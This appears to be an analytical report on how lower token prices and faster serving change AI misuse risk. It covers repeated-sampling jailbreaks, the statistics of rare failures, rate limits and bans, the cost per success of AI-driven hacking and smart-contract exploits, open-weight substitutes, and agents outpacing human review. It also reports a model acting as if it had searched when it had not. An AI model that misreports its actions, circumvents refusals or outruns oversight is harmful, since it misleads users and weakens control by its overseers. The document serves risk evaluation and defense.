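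HealthBench scores rose by 14 points when models could submit repeatedly, but that result credits each run with its best submission. The models often replaced a good answer with a worse one, and a user who couldn't tell the two apart would lose part of the gain. The grader was also noisy. McFadyen and colleagues argue that its errors cancel out because they go in both directions, but the errors would not cancel completely when the score depends on the best of several attempts. METR quotes earlier work that found a similar limit elsewhere. Without an automatic check, common methods of choosing among a model's answers stopped improving after several hundred samples.

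None of these studies used a dedicated biology benchmark, so applying their results to biological weapons requires inference. An agent attacking a server gets feedback within seconds and can try another exploit, while a model planning laboratory work gets none until someone runs the experiment, which may take days and requires materials that cost the same even when tokens get cheaper. A larger token budget should therefore help less in biology than in cyber, at least for advice about laboratory work. Computational biology is closer to the cyber case, because software returns a result the agent can check.

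HealthBench alone is not enough evidence that the curve for biology is flat. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 8 points between 64,000 and 5 million tokens, even though they had no tools and, in one condition, no feedback. Longer work can evidently improve answers to expert questions even when nothing outside the model confirms them. A developer that wants to know how a price cut affects biological risk would have to measure the curve for biology separately.

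### What the tokens cost

AISI's cyber runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. If a full run costs $60, the rate is $1.20 per million tokens. That is well below the $10 per million tokens in the running example, probably because an agent rereads much of the same text at every step and developers charge less for repeated input. The table shows what runs of different lengths would cost at that rate and after a tenfold price cut.

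| Tokens per run | At $1.20 per million | At $0.12 per million | What evaluators found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | $3 | $0.30 | Cyber horizon of about 2 hours |
| 10 million | $12 | $1.20 | About 8% of AISI's cyber tasks need at least this much |
| 30 million | $36 | $3.60 | Smallest budget with which any model completed The Last Ones |
| 50 million | $60 | $6 | Cyber horizon of about 14 hours |
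| 1 billion | $1,200 | $120 | A recent model used up to this much on MirrorCode |

After the price cut, an attacker with $12 to spend on a run can buy 100 million tokens instead of 10 million. That is enough for the harder cyber tasks and more than three times the smallest budget with which a model completed The Last Ones. An attacker with $100 could afford 83 million tokens before the cut, so a test that stopped at 10 million was too small for that attacker on the day of release, and the lower price widens the gap. Individuals would notice the cut most on work that takes weeks, where the price of an attempt drops from $1,200 to $120.

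Even when a longer run is affordable, several shorter ones may be better value. Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. On hard tasks, this first falls as the budget per attempt grows, because very short runs almost never succeed. It later rises as more of the spending goes to runs that can no longer succeed. If the model in the example cost $1.20 per million tokens and succeeded once in 50 attempts of 10 million tokens, each success would cost $600. After the price cut, that would fall to $60, and an attempt of 100 million tokens would cost $12. The longer attempt would be better value only if it succeeded more than 20% of the time.

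## What do more attempts do to rare failures and to safeguards?

An attacker can spend the savings from a price cut on repeating a short request rather than on one longer run. Repetition mainly threatens refusals, because a model usually samples its words at random and may refuse a harmful request thousands of times before complying. Such an answer counts as a failure below, since a safeguard should have prevented it.

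### The formula and the rule of three

Suppose each attempt fails in this sense with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that one attempt does not fail is 1 − p, and the probability that none of n attempts fails is (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

The developer has to estimate p from its test results, which may show no failures. If m tests produce no failures, the highest plausible p is the one that would give that result only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^m = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/m, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 3 in 10,000.

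If a short request costs 10 cents, an attacker with $100 can make 1,000 attempts. At a failure rate of 0.0003, the chance of at least one failure is 26%. If the price drops to 1 cent, the same $100 buys 10,000 attempts and the chance rises to 95%, although neither the model nor the test has changed.

| Price per attempt | Attempts for $100 | Highest plausible chance of a failure, given 10,000 clean tests | Clean tests needed to lower that chance to 5% |
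|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 1,000 | 26% | 58,000 |
| 5 cents | 2,000 | 45% | 117,000 |
| 2 cents | 5,000 | 78% | 292,000 |
| 1 cent | 10,000 | 95% | 584,000 |

These percentages are upper limits. If the true failure rate were 1 in 100,000, the attacker's chance of success after 10,000 attempts would be about 10%. A developer who saw no failures in 10,000 tests could not tell whether the true rate was that low or high enough to produce the percentages above.

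The price per test falls as the number of tests in the last column rises, so the total is about $5,800 in every row at the prices users pay. That is 58 times the attacker's $100 budget, and checking the answers costs extra. This is affordable, but testing against an attacker with $10,000 would cost $580,000 for each kind of failure, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate rare failures without waiting for them to occur.

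### Why attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of failure, but some requests are much more likely to cause a failure than others. Suppose two models each comply with 1% of harmful requests on the first attempt. One has a 1% chance of complying each time it receives any of the requests, so after 1,000 attempts at each, it will have complied with practically all of them at least once. The other always complies with one request in a hundred and never with the rest, so repeating requests doesn't help the attacker.

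Real models fall between these extremes. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests, none worded to get around refusals. For each request, it compared one answer, generated by always choosing the most probable token, with 10,000 randomly drawn answers.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
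|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

More than four-fifths of the 313 requests never failed in 10,000 attempts, whereas almost certainly all of them would have failed at least once if each had failed at Olmo's single-answer rate of 0.3%. The right-hand column may still be too high, because an automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and its mistakes also add up over repeated attempts. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would make about 63% of requests appear to fail even if the model never complied.

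Differences between prompts also weaken the rule of three. A developer that sends 100 prompts 100 times each gets 10,000 answers but tests only 100 prompts. If none of the answers is a failure, up to 3% of other prompts of the same kind could still fail often.

An attacker also doesn't have to use the developer's prompts. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword the requests, without trying to defeat refusals, failure rates shifted by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the most effective of 25 rewordings raised Phi-4's estimated rate from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) studied a different problem, answers that run on far too long, and found that estimates for the same model also varied substantially with how the prompts were generated. An attacker who notices that one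 wording works better can keep using it, and the developer's average p then understates the risk.

Serving conditions can also make the results of different attempts correlated. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) lists temporary server effects and rate limiting among the possible causes. 10,000 correlated tests provide less information than 10,000 independent ones, so the true upper limit on p is higher than 3/m.

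### Predicting many attempts from few

In a 2024 experiment, Hughes and colleagues found that attacks succeeded on a larger share of harmful requests as the number of attempts rose. The share grew along a regular curve, whose slope differed between models and attacks. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the curve to variation in failure rates across requests.

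A request with failure rate θ survives N attempts without a failure with probability (1 − θ)^N. Requests with high rates tend to fail early, so those that remain increasingly have very low rates. Feng and colleagues assume that the rates follow a beta distribution, a family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. The share of requests that survive then shrinks in proportion to N^−α, where a smaller α means that more requests have rates near zero. If α is 0.4, ten times as many attempts cut the surviving share by a factor of about 2.5 (10^0.4). If all requests had the same failure rate, the share would fall exponentially.

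They tested this on 159 harmful requests with two models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini), three automated attacks and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the share of requests that would fail at least once in 1,000 attempts, a tenfold increase that matches the price cut. The average error was 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method that extrapolates from each request's observed failure rate was off by 12 points, largely because it assumes that a request with no failures in 100 attempts can never fail. The better method still underestimated the share in nine of the 12 combinations of model, attack and judge, once by 6 points. In all 12, at least 72% of requests eventually failed, so the small samples already contained many failures on which to base the predictions.

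A developer whose tests found no failures has none to extrapolate from. For this case, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each test prompt produces a harmful answer, which can be tiny without being zero. For a specific harmful text, the model's token probabilities give this number without waiting for the text to appear. The paper then examines how the highest probability in a set of prompts grows with the size of the set.

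Suppose the most failure-prone of 100 prompts has a failure probability of 10^−6, and the most failure-prone of 1,000 has a probability of 10^−5. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a sixth, and the forecast rests on the assumption that it shrinks by another sixth with every further tenfold increase in prompts. That gives about 10^−4.2 for 10,000 prompts and 10^−3.5, or 1 in 3,000, for 100,000. In practice, Jones and colleagues fitted the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

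They tested the forecasts on four Claude models, using requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% came within a factor of ten of the true value. In forecasts of the highest single-prompt risk, across all the set sizes they tried, 72% came within a factor of ten and 34% were too low.

If an attacker sends n different prompts once each, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the chance that prompt i produces a failure. This can be high even if every pᵢ is low. Forecasts of this combined risk from 1,000 prompts were typically off by a factor of about 20.

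Such forecasts can alert a developer to a serious risk that tests did not reveal, but they are too rough to measure the effect of a particular price cut. A tenfold cut multiplies the number of attempts by ten, which is within the forecasts' usual error. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one exact text, although many other answers would have been just as harmful. The simulated users did not adapt to the model's replies, and the larger set of prompts always contained the same kinds as the smaller one.

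Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed to measure a rare failure. They draw answers from an altered copy of the model that fails more often, then weight each answer to correct for how much less likely the original model was to produce it. For failure rates around 1 in 10,000, about 500 samples were enough. The method requires access to the model's weights, which a developer has and most outside evaluators don't.

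### Repeated stress tests

Broadwater borrowed the idea of a stress test from electronics, where engineers expose parts to heat or vibration to make faults appear sooner. The experiment used 90 prompts from 18 risk categories and four models: GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. For comparison, a conventional test collected three answers per prompt. The stress test collected up to 100, at three settings of temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words.

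In the conventional test, Gemma scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS 0.989. In the stress test, Gemma failed in 19.5% of answers and GPT-OSS in 7.8%, though these rates depend heavily on what counts as a failure. Most of Gemma's failures were answers that neither gave harmful instructions nor clearly refused, and most of GPT-OSS's were incoherent text. The rate of plainly harmful answers was 5.4% for Gemma and 1.3% for GPT-OSS.

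Broadwater concludes that shallow tests hide differences between models. But if the stress-test answers are scored by the conventional test's rules, which give half credit for an unclear refusal, Gemma gets about 0.88, well below 0.978. More samples make an average more precise but don't change its expected value, so something other than the number of samples must account for the gap. The main results also use temperature zero, at which a model nominally gives the same answer every time, so the 100 answers to a prompt were probably far from independent.

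Broadwater estimates that generating 50 answers to each of 225 prompts costs about $0.95 per model, compared with $0.06 for three answers to each. At that price, a developer could easily repeat the test after a change in serving. The estimates settled after 20 to 50 answers per prompt, which is enough to measure failure rates of several percent. That is far too few for rare failures, because even 100 answers to a prompt without a failure are compatible with a 3% failure rate.

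### Measuring an attacker's effort in computation

Counting attempts gives each one equal weight, although some kinds of attack use far more computation per attempt than others. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) instead counted the arithmetic operations an attack requires, including those used by any helper model and by the judge that checks the answers. They ran three kinds of automated attack on ten open models of up to 8 billion parameters, using two sets of harmful tasks. Their main measure is the average computation an attack uses before it succeeds on half of the tasks.

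This measure can separate models on which attacks have similar success rates. Within ten queries, the attack that used the least computation succeeded on 99% of tasks against the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) and 94% against the largest in the study (7 billion), but it took 2.8 times as much computation to reach the halfway mark on the larger model. The attack that used the most computation took 20 times as much on the larger model. Much of that increase probably reflects the model's size, since a model with about 15 times as many parameters takes about 15 times as much computation per token.

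Resistance also varied by type of attack and harm. Extra safety training slightly increased the computation needed to defeat a Qwen3 model with the least compute-intensive attack, but it raised the success rate of the most compute-intensive one from 36% to 67%. The computation needed to defeat the safety-trained model differed about fivefold between categories of harm.

If the weights and the calculation stay the same after a price cut, so does the computation needed to defeat the model, and the developer can convert the old compute-based curve into dollars at the new price. Only the part of the attack that runs on the developer's service gets cheaper. If a helper model accounts for half of the original cost, a tenfold cut in the target model's price lowers the total by 45%.

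The conversion is valid only for the conditions the original test covered. Ehghaghi and colleagues stopped at ten queries per task, while the attacker in the example can afford 10,000. They also didn't test any large commercial models or any attacks that adapt to a specific defense.

### Ordinary traffic

Failures also occur when nobody is trying to cause them, and their number grows with use. Angell and colleagues give the example of a model that produces a harmful answer once in a million queries and receives a million queries a day. It produces one harmful answer a day on average, with a 63% chance of at least one on any given day. If a lower price brings ten times as many queries, the average rises to ten a day. This average is the number of queries times the failure rate, so it holds even if failures come in clusters. Each user's risk per query stays the same, but a deliberate attacker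 who can make more attempts has a better chance of the single success they need.

Developers can measure common failures of this kind before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehavior in those replies. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of those OpenAI later observed. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for replies in which the model used a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

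The method is likely to miss very rare failures. With about 700,000 conversations, Williams and colleagues could expect to notice a new type of misbehavior only if it occurred in at least 3 of every 100,000 replies. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

In their data, the rate of the typical category of misbehavior also varied more while a single model was in service than from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt, other adjustments, and changes in what people ask may each explain part of this. A price cut that attracts new kinds of users could therefore change the failure rate as well as the number of queries.

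### Safeguards that limit attempts

None of these studies measured how well rate limits, account bans or filters work against repeated attempts, so the figures below are hypothetical. They again assume a failure rate of 0.0003, the highest rate consistent with 10,000 tests without a failure.

A rate limit caps the number of attempts whatever they cost. With a limit of 200 requests a day, one account can make 1,400 attempts in a week, which gives a 34% chance of at least one failure, even if the attacker could afford 10,000 attempts. The limit stops working if the attacker opens eight accounts or the developer raises it when cutting prices. Business customers may also need limits far above 200 a day.

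Bans can break the link between price and the chance of a failure more completely. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of getting the account closed. The attack on that account ends with either a failure or a ban, and the chance that the failure comes first is p/(p + q), where p and q are the chances of a failure and a ban per attempt. Here it is 0.0003/0.0103, or about 3%, whatever the price per attempt. The cost of a new account matters instead, because ten accounts would bring the chance back to 26% and a hundred to 95%. Identity checks or a deposit would raise that cost.

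Bans also have to take effect quickly. If the developer needs an hour to review a suspicious account, the attacker can use that hour to send requests in parallel, and faster serving lets more of them finish before the ban. A rate limit helps by capping how many requests the attacker can make during that hour.

A filter that blocks harmful answers lowers p, but the number of attempts still depends on the price. If the filter misses 1 harmful answer in 100, the chance of a failure getting through in 10,000 attempts drops from 95% to 3%. Another tenfold price cut would raise it to 26%. The real benefit may be smaller, because a filter that misses one answer will probably miss similar ones, and an attacker can look for them. A filter works better when its alerts also count toward a ban.

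All three safeguards depend on the developer controlling the service, so they don't affect an attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware. Attackers can also develop attacks on one model and use them against another. When Ehghaghi and colleagues did this with two open models, the attacks succeeded on 15% of tasks against the second. The success rate leveled off after the first few queries, so a rate limit on the second model would have done little to stop the attacks.

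## What does a lower price change for attackers and defenders?

An attacker who can afford more attempts has a reason to make them only if the expected gain from a success exceeds its total cost. The attempts cost c/p per success on average, where c is the cost of an attempt and p is its chance of working. The total also includes other costs, such as servers, accounts and people's time. For an attacker who wants to do damage rather than earn money, the gain is the most they would pay to do that damage.

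### One price cut, two attacks

In the running example, each attempt cost $100 in January and one in 50 succeeded, so a break-in cost $5,000. In September it costs $500. Suppose the attacker has $300 of other costs per break-in and can sell the stolen data for $2,000. The attack would have lost $3,300 in January and earns $1,200 in September. The price cut also makes any other target worth between $800 and $5,300 profitable to attack.

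An extortion gang might use the same model but also spend $100,000 per victim on people who research the company, negotiate the ransom and launder the money. Its total cost per victim falls from $105,000 to $100,500, or about 4%. Few victims are worth between those two amounts to the gang, so the lower price hardly changes whom it attacks.

The averages don't show the risk that every attempt fails. In January, an attacker with $5,000 could pay for 50 attempts and had a 36% chance of getting nothing. In September, the same money buys 500 attempts, and that chance is practically zero. A price cut therefore also opens an attack to people who could not have afforded a long run of failures.

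### A measured case near break-even

Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a research program run with Anthropic, measured both sides of this calculation for smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move money. In October 2025 they ran OpenAI's GPT-5 once against each of 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, using a simulated blockchain so nobody lost money. The runs cost $3,476, or $1.22 each, and found two flaws worth $3,694 together. On average, each flaw cost $1,738 to find and would have brought in $1,847, a profit of $109.

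At a tenth of the price, each success would cost $174 and yield a profit of about $1,670. An attacker could also scan more contracts. The researchers started with 23,500 contracts with public source code and kept only those with at least $1,000 in funds available for trading. At that price, an attacker could scan all 23,500 for about $2,900, less than the researchers spent on an eighth of them.

With only two successes, the true cost per success could plausibly be between about $480 and $14,000, so at the original price the attack might have been very profitable or lost a lot of money. A tenfold price cut would lower the range to about $48 to $1,400, and the attack would be profitable even at the top of that range if revenue did not fall. Revenue might fall, because attackers compete for the same flaws. Four days after the agents found one of the two flaws, a real attacker used it to take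 about $1,000.

### What finding and exploiting flaws costs

Ordinary software flaws have no such obvious cash value, but the cost of finding them is also known in a few cases. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes about 1,000 runs of Anthropic's model on one operating system. The runs cost under $20,000 and produced one critical flaw and several dozen lesser findings. The run that found the critical flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it, so finding it cost close to $20,000. Several hundred runs on a widely used media library cost roughly $10,000 and also found several important flaws.

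After finding a flaw, an attacker still needs an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. The Anthropic team gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws. The model picked 40 as promising, and more than half of its attempts to exploit those succeeded. One of the more difficult exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. If every attempt had cost that much, a working exploit would have cost less than $4,000 on average, and a tenfold price cut would bring that below $400.

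A lower price does not help an attack that has no chance of success. In several thousand scans of another operating system's core, Mythos Preview found flaws that could be triggered remotely, but it could not exploit any of them because other layers of defense blocked it. Carlini and colleagues distinguish defenses that form a hard barrier from those that only make an attack tedious. The second kind works by adding steps, which a model needs tokens to complete, so cheaper tokens weaken these defenses but not hard barriers.

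Other tasks are already so cheap that a lower price would matter only to someone attacking hundreds or thousands of targets. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 on the RAND set of hacking challenges. People using 2025 chatbots had almost never solved the harder ones, even with eight hours to try. The newer models solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that required no security knowledge. A tenfold price cut would save an attacker less than $18 on the whole set. Slashdot quotes a similar result from AISI, in which GPT-5.5 solved a difficult reverse-engineering task for $1.73.

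### Would a human have been cheaper?

In an April blog post, *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, Bowley (2026) calculated that a human expert would have been cheaper than Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack. Bowley started with a 100-million-token run of the older Claude Opus 4.6, which cost about $80. He multiplied this by five for Mythos Preview's higher price, then roughly doubled it because the later steps of the attack use more tokens, which gave $880 per run. Since 3 of 10 runs succeeded, each success would have cost $2,900 to $3,500. A human working for 14 hours at $125 to $190 an hour would have charged roughly $1,750 to $2,650.

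The doubling is probably a mistake, because AISI capped Mythos Preview at 100 million tokens per run and the $80 run had already used that many. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, gives a cost of about $85 for a full run of Opus 4.6. At five times the price, a full run would cost about $425, assuming a similar mix of new and repeated text. The same post gives the human time as 20 hours instead of 14.

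| Who carries out the attack | Cost per run | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April, Bowley's estimate | $880 | 3 of 10 | $2,900 to $3,500 |
| Mythos Preview, April, with the token cap | $425 | 3 of 10 | about $1,420 |
| Newer version of Mythos Preview, May | $425 | 6 of 10 | about $710 |
| Human expert, 14 hours | | assumed certain | $1,750 to $2,650 |
| Human expert, 20 hours | | assumed certain | $2,500 to $3,800 |

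With these corrections, the model was already cheaper in April. The May success rate comes from AISI's test of a later version of the model with different weights.

By December the human and model costs were no longer close. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives an estimated cost of $50 for GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run. Even if its average run cost ten times as much, a success would cost $500, far less than Bowley's estimate for a human to break into the easier network. An attack on a real company would cost more, because the test had no security team defending the network, the model's safeguards were off, and a setup error gave it a head start.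 But the human estimate also assumes an undefended network, and few criminals can hire a consultant at the normal hourly rate.

Almost all of this change came from new models. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did not solve Zero Energy in any attempt, and making those attempts cheaper would not have changed that.

### Harms that depend on more than tokens

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, compares the resources for a harmful project to the rungs of a ladder. AI can supply some rungs, such as information, code or troubleshooting, but not others, such as enriched uranium, laboratory equipment or an audience that trusts a propagandist.

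The best evidence comes from biology. In one study cited by CSIS, novices who used an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus as people who had only the internet. But in a separate trial with 153 participants doing laboratory work, access to mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether they completed a series of steps. The participants presumably didn't pay for the models, so the trial in effect tested a price of zero. A trial of that size could have missed a modest benefit, and newer models may help more.

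Even where AI contributes, most of the cost can come from other work. In August 2026, researchers used AI to design genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Experts had to synthesize and test nearly 300 designs to get 16 that worked, or about 18 for each success.

CSIS warns that AI may help an established laboratory or a skilled insider more, because they already have the other resources. But such organizations could usually have afforded the tokens at the old price. A price cut matters most to people who have everything an attack needs except the money for computation. That group is probably small in biology and much larger in cybersecurity, where the only equipment needed is a computer.

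### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same cheap tokens to look for their own weaknesses. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute's engineers spent two weeks using several models to attack a copy of their research platform. One model, starting with an ordinary researcher's access, found a five-step route to other users' data for under £150 in tokens. The engineers fixed the problem, which they thought a routine review would probably have missed. Tokens for the whole project cost less than £1,000.

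People's time was the larger cost. Having a model read the source code was the easiest method to set up and produced the most reports of serious problems, but many of those were exaggerated or harmless, and only the most experienced engineers could sort them. If a single engineer had worked on the project full-time at £50 an hour, labor would have cost £4,000, and a tenfold cut in the model's price would have lowered the total cost by at most 18%. Several people took part, so the real saving would be smaller. An attacker has less sorting to do, because trying an exploit shows whether it works.

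Defenders have one large advantage because they know what they want to protect. In the smart-contract study, an attacker had to spend $1,738 on scans to find one contract worth robbing, but the owner of that contract could have scanned it for $1.22. One scan might miss the flaw, but the owner could scan the contract more than 1,400 times for what the attacker spent.

Cheaper models can also help with repairs and monitoring. CSIS reports that systems in a US government competition found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. After OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the company used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

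### Do the two effects cancel?

The effects on attackers and defenders would cancel out only if defenders could act on what they find as quickly as attackers can, and so far repairs have been much slower than discovery. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found. Anthropic reported patches for the few it described publicly, but thousands of serious ones were still going through human checks and disclosure.

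A patch can help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos turned newly disclosed flaws into working exploits in hours, a job that used to take weeks. If users install a patch an average of 30 days after its release and an exploit takes 14 days to write, they are exposed for 16 days. If the exploit takes half a day, they are exposed for 29.5 days and would have to install patches almost twice as fast to get back to 16.

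That change in speed came from a more capable model. A tenfold price cut also lets an attacker write exploits for ten times as many patches with the same money. Organizations can't install ten times as many patches in response, because installation depends on staff, testing and how often systems can be restarted. Anthropic's researchers advise companies to install updates sooner and automatically where possible.

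A price cut also gives defenders no head start. Anthropic first released Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source developers, so they could repair important software before others had a similar model. When a developer cuts the price of a model already on sale, attackers and defenders get the lower price on the same day. Large software companies could probably afford the scans before, so smaller organizations should gain more from the cut. But smaller organizations are less likely to have engineers who can act on the results.

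Over a longer period, the balance may favor defenders. When maintainers repair a flaw, everyone who installs the update is rid of it, so the stock of old flaws shrinks. Carlini and colleagues cite fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. Security experts once feared that these tools would mostly help attackers, but fuzzers are now a standard part of defense. The researchers expect language models to end up helping defenders too, after a difficult transition. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that forecast, but fuzzers are a reasonable precedent.

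The net effect of a price cut therefore depends on how quickly the people at risk can make repairs. AISI fixed its own cloud platform during a two-week project, while owners of old devices may never install a patch. Most cyber evaluations can't measure this balance because their targets are passive. Sperisen and colleagues argue that tests now need active defenders, who could also use AI.

### When another model already offers the same for less

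An attacker who is free to choose will use the model with the lowest cost per success. A price cut on an old model therefore makes an attack cheaper only if that model is the cheapest option after the cut. If an open-weight model can already achieve the September break-in for $300, cutting the cost with the developer's model from $5,000 to $500 doesn't help the attacker. This is the marginal-risk argument, which holds that what matters about a change is how much it adds to existing risk. Some developers' safety policies also allow for this argument.

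The evidence for this is fairly strong in cybersecurity. In July 2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier, usually for less money. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards. If the lag is typical, a model released in January has an equivalent without safeguards by August, before the September price cut in the example.

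AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) suggests that the lag has stayed about the same. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public in November, matched an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks. Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) reports that Kimi refused no tasks and cost about $42 per successful run.

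New closed models can also make old ones irrelevant. In a test on web browser flaws, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview produced 181. If both models made the same number of attempts of similar length, Opus 4.6 would have needed a price cut of about 18-fold to match Mythos Preview's cost per exploit, even with Mythos Preview at five times the price per token.

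The argument fails for a model that is still ahead of its competitors. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test from July, found that this open-weight model performed significantly below the newest closed models. A price cut on one of those closed models would have given attackers cheap access to cyber capabilities they could not get elsewhere. Price cuts can come early in a model's life, as when OpenAI cut o3's price less than two months after releasing it.

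The alternative also has to match the old model on the harmful task. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short cyber tasks, but on The Last Ones it matched only the older Opus 4.5 and tended to stall around step 11 of 32. A full-length run with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19 but made even less progress. AISI tested only cyber skills in this comparison, so the results don't support the same argument about biology.

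Safeguards also complicate the comparison. A newer closed model may be more capable but have better filters and stricter identity checks. If the old model is easier to misuse, it may still be the cheapest way to carry out an attack after a price cut, despite its lower ability. The developer would have to compare what an attacker would pay per successful attack with each model, including the cost of getting past its safeguards.

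Small price cuts can also add up. If five developers in turn each undercut the cheapest available model by 20%, each can correctly say that its own cut made little difference, but together they have lowered the price by 67%. Comparing today's lowest price with the lowest price at the time of the last evaluation would show the full drop, but not which of the five should test again.

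## What changes when agents run faster, for longer or in larger numbers?

Cheaper and faster serving could also lead to damage that nobody intended. After the September price cut, a company might run ten times as many coding agents or leave each one to work for days. The January evaluation tested one agent at a time, stopped it after at most 10 million tokens and recorded only whether it broke in. It can't show whether people could keep up with faster agents, how an agent behaves late in a long job, or how agents affect each other.

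### Speed and human review

If a faster service produces the same outputs, the agent takes the same steps and succeeds equally often, so its score on an earlier evaluation would not change unless the test had a time limit. But the agent can do more before a person reacts. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, up to 14 times faster than usual, at up to 750 tokens per second. Suppose a monitoring system alerts an engineer, who takes ten minutes to read the log and stop the agent. At the usual speed of about 54 tokens per second, the agent could write about 32,000 tokens in that time, enough for 32 actions if each takes 1,000 tokens. At 750 tokens per second, it could write 450,000 tokens, enough for 450 actions.

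Faster text generation speeds up an agent by a smaller factor, because agents also spend time on other steps. OpenAI estimates how long a coding task takes by adding the time spent reading the input, generating the output, running tools and communicating over the network. If generation takes half of an agent's time, making it 14 times faster makes the agent only 1.9 times faster overall (1 / (0.5 + 0.5/14)). For the same speedup in generation to make the agent five times faster, generation would have to take up about 86% of its time.

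Suppose cheaper, faster serving lets a company's agents go from 100 software changes a day to 500. If its engineers used to read all 100 and can still read only 100, 80% of the changes now go unread. In general, the new share that people read equals the old share times the factor by which review capacity grew, divided by the factor by which output grew.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers at a software company whose output roughly tripled. The study covered January 2024 to April 2026, during which AI came to write about 90% of the company's pull requests, or proposed code changes.

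| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changes | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of people reviewing | 1 | 1.5 |
| Changes with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

With 1.5 times as many reviewers and 3.1 times as many changes, the formula predicts that the share of changes with any human review would fall to 43%. It fell only to 68%, because reviewers approved many more changes without comment. The formula also predicts that 19% of changes would get a written comment, close to the 21% in the data. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout. Each reviewer's capacity for careful review therefore seems to have been roughly fixed, while quick approvals could increase. If output rose fivefold with no additional reviewers,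 about 8% of changes would get a written comment.

The number of changes that no person reviewed grew faster than output. At the start, 11 of every 100 changes had no human review. Later, for every 100 original changes there were 310, of which about 99 had no human review, roughly a ninefold increase.

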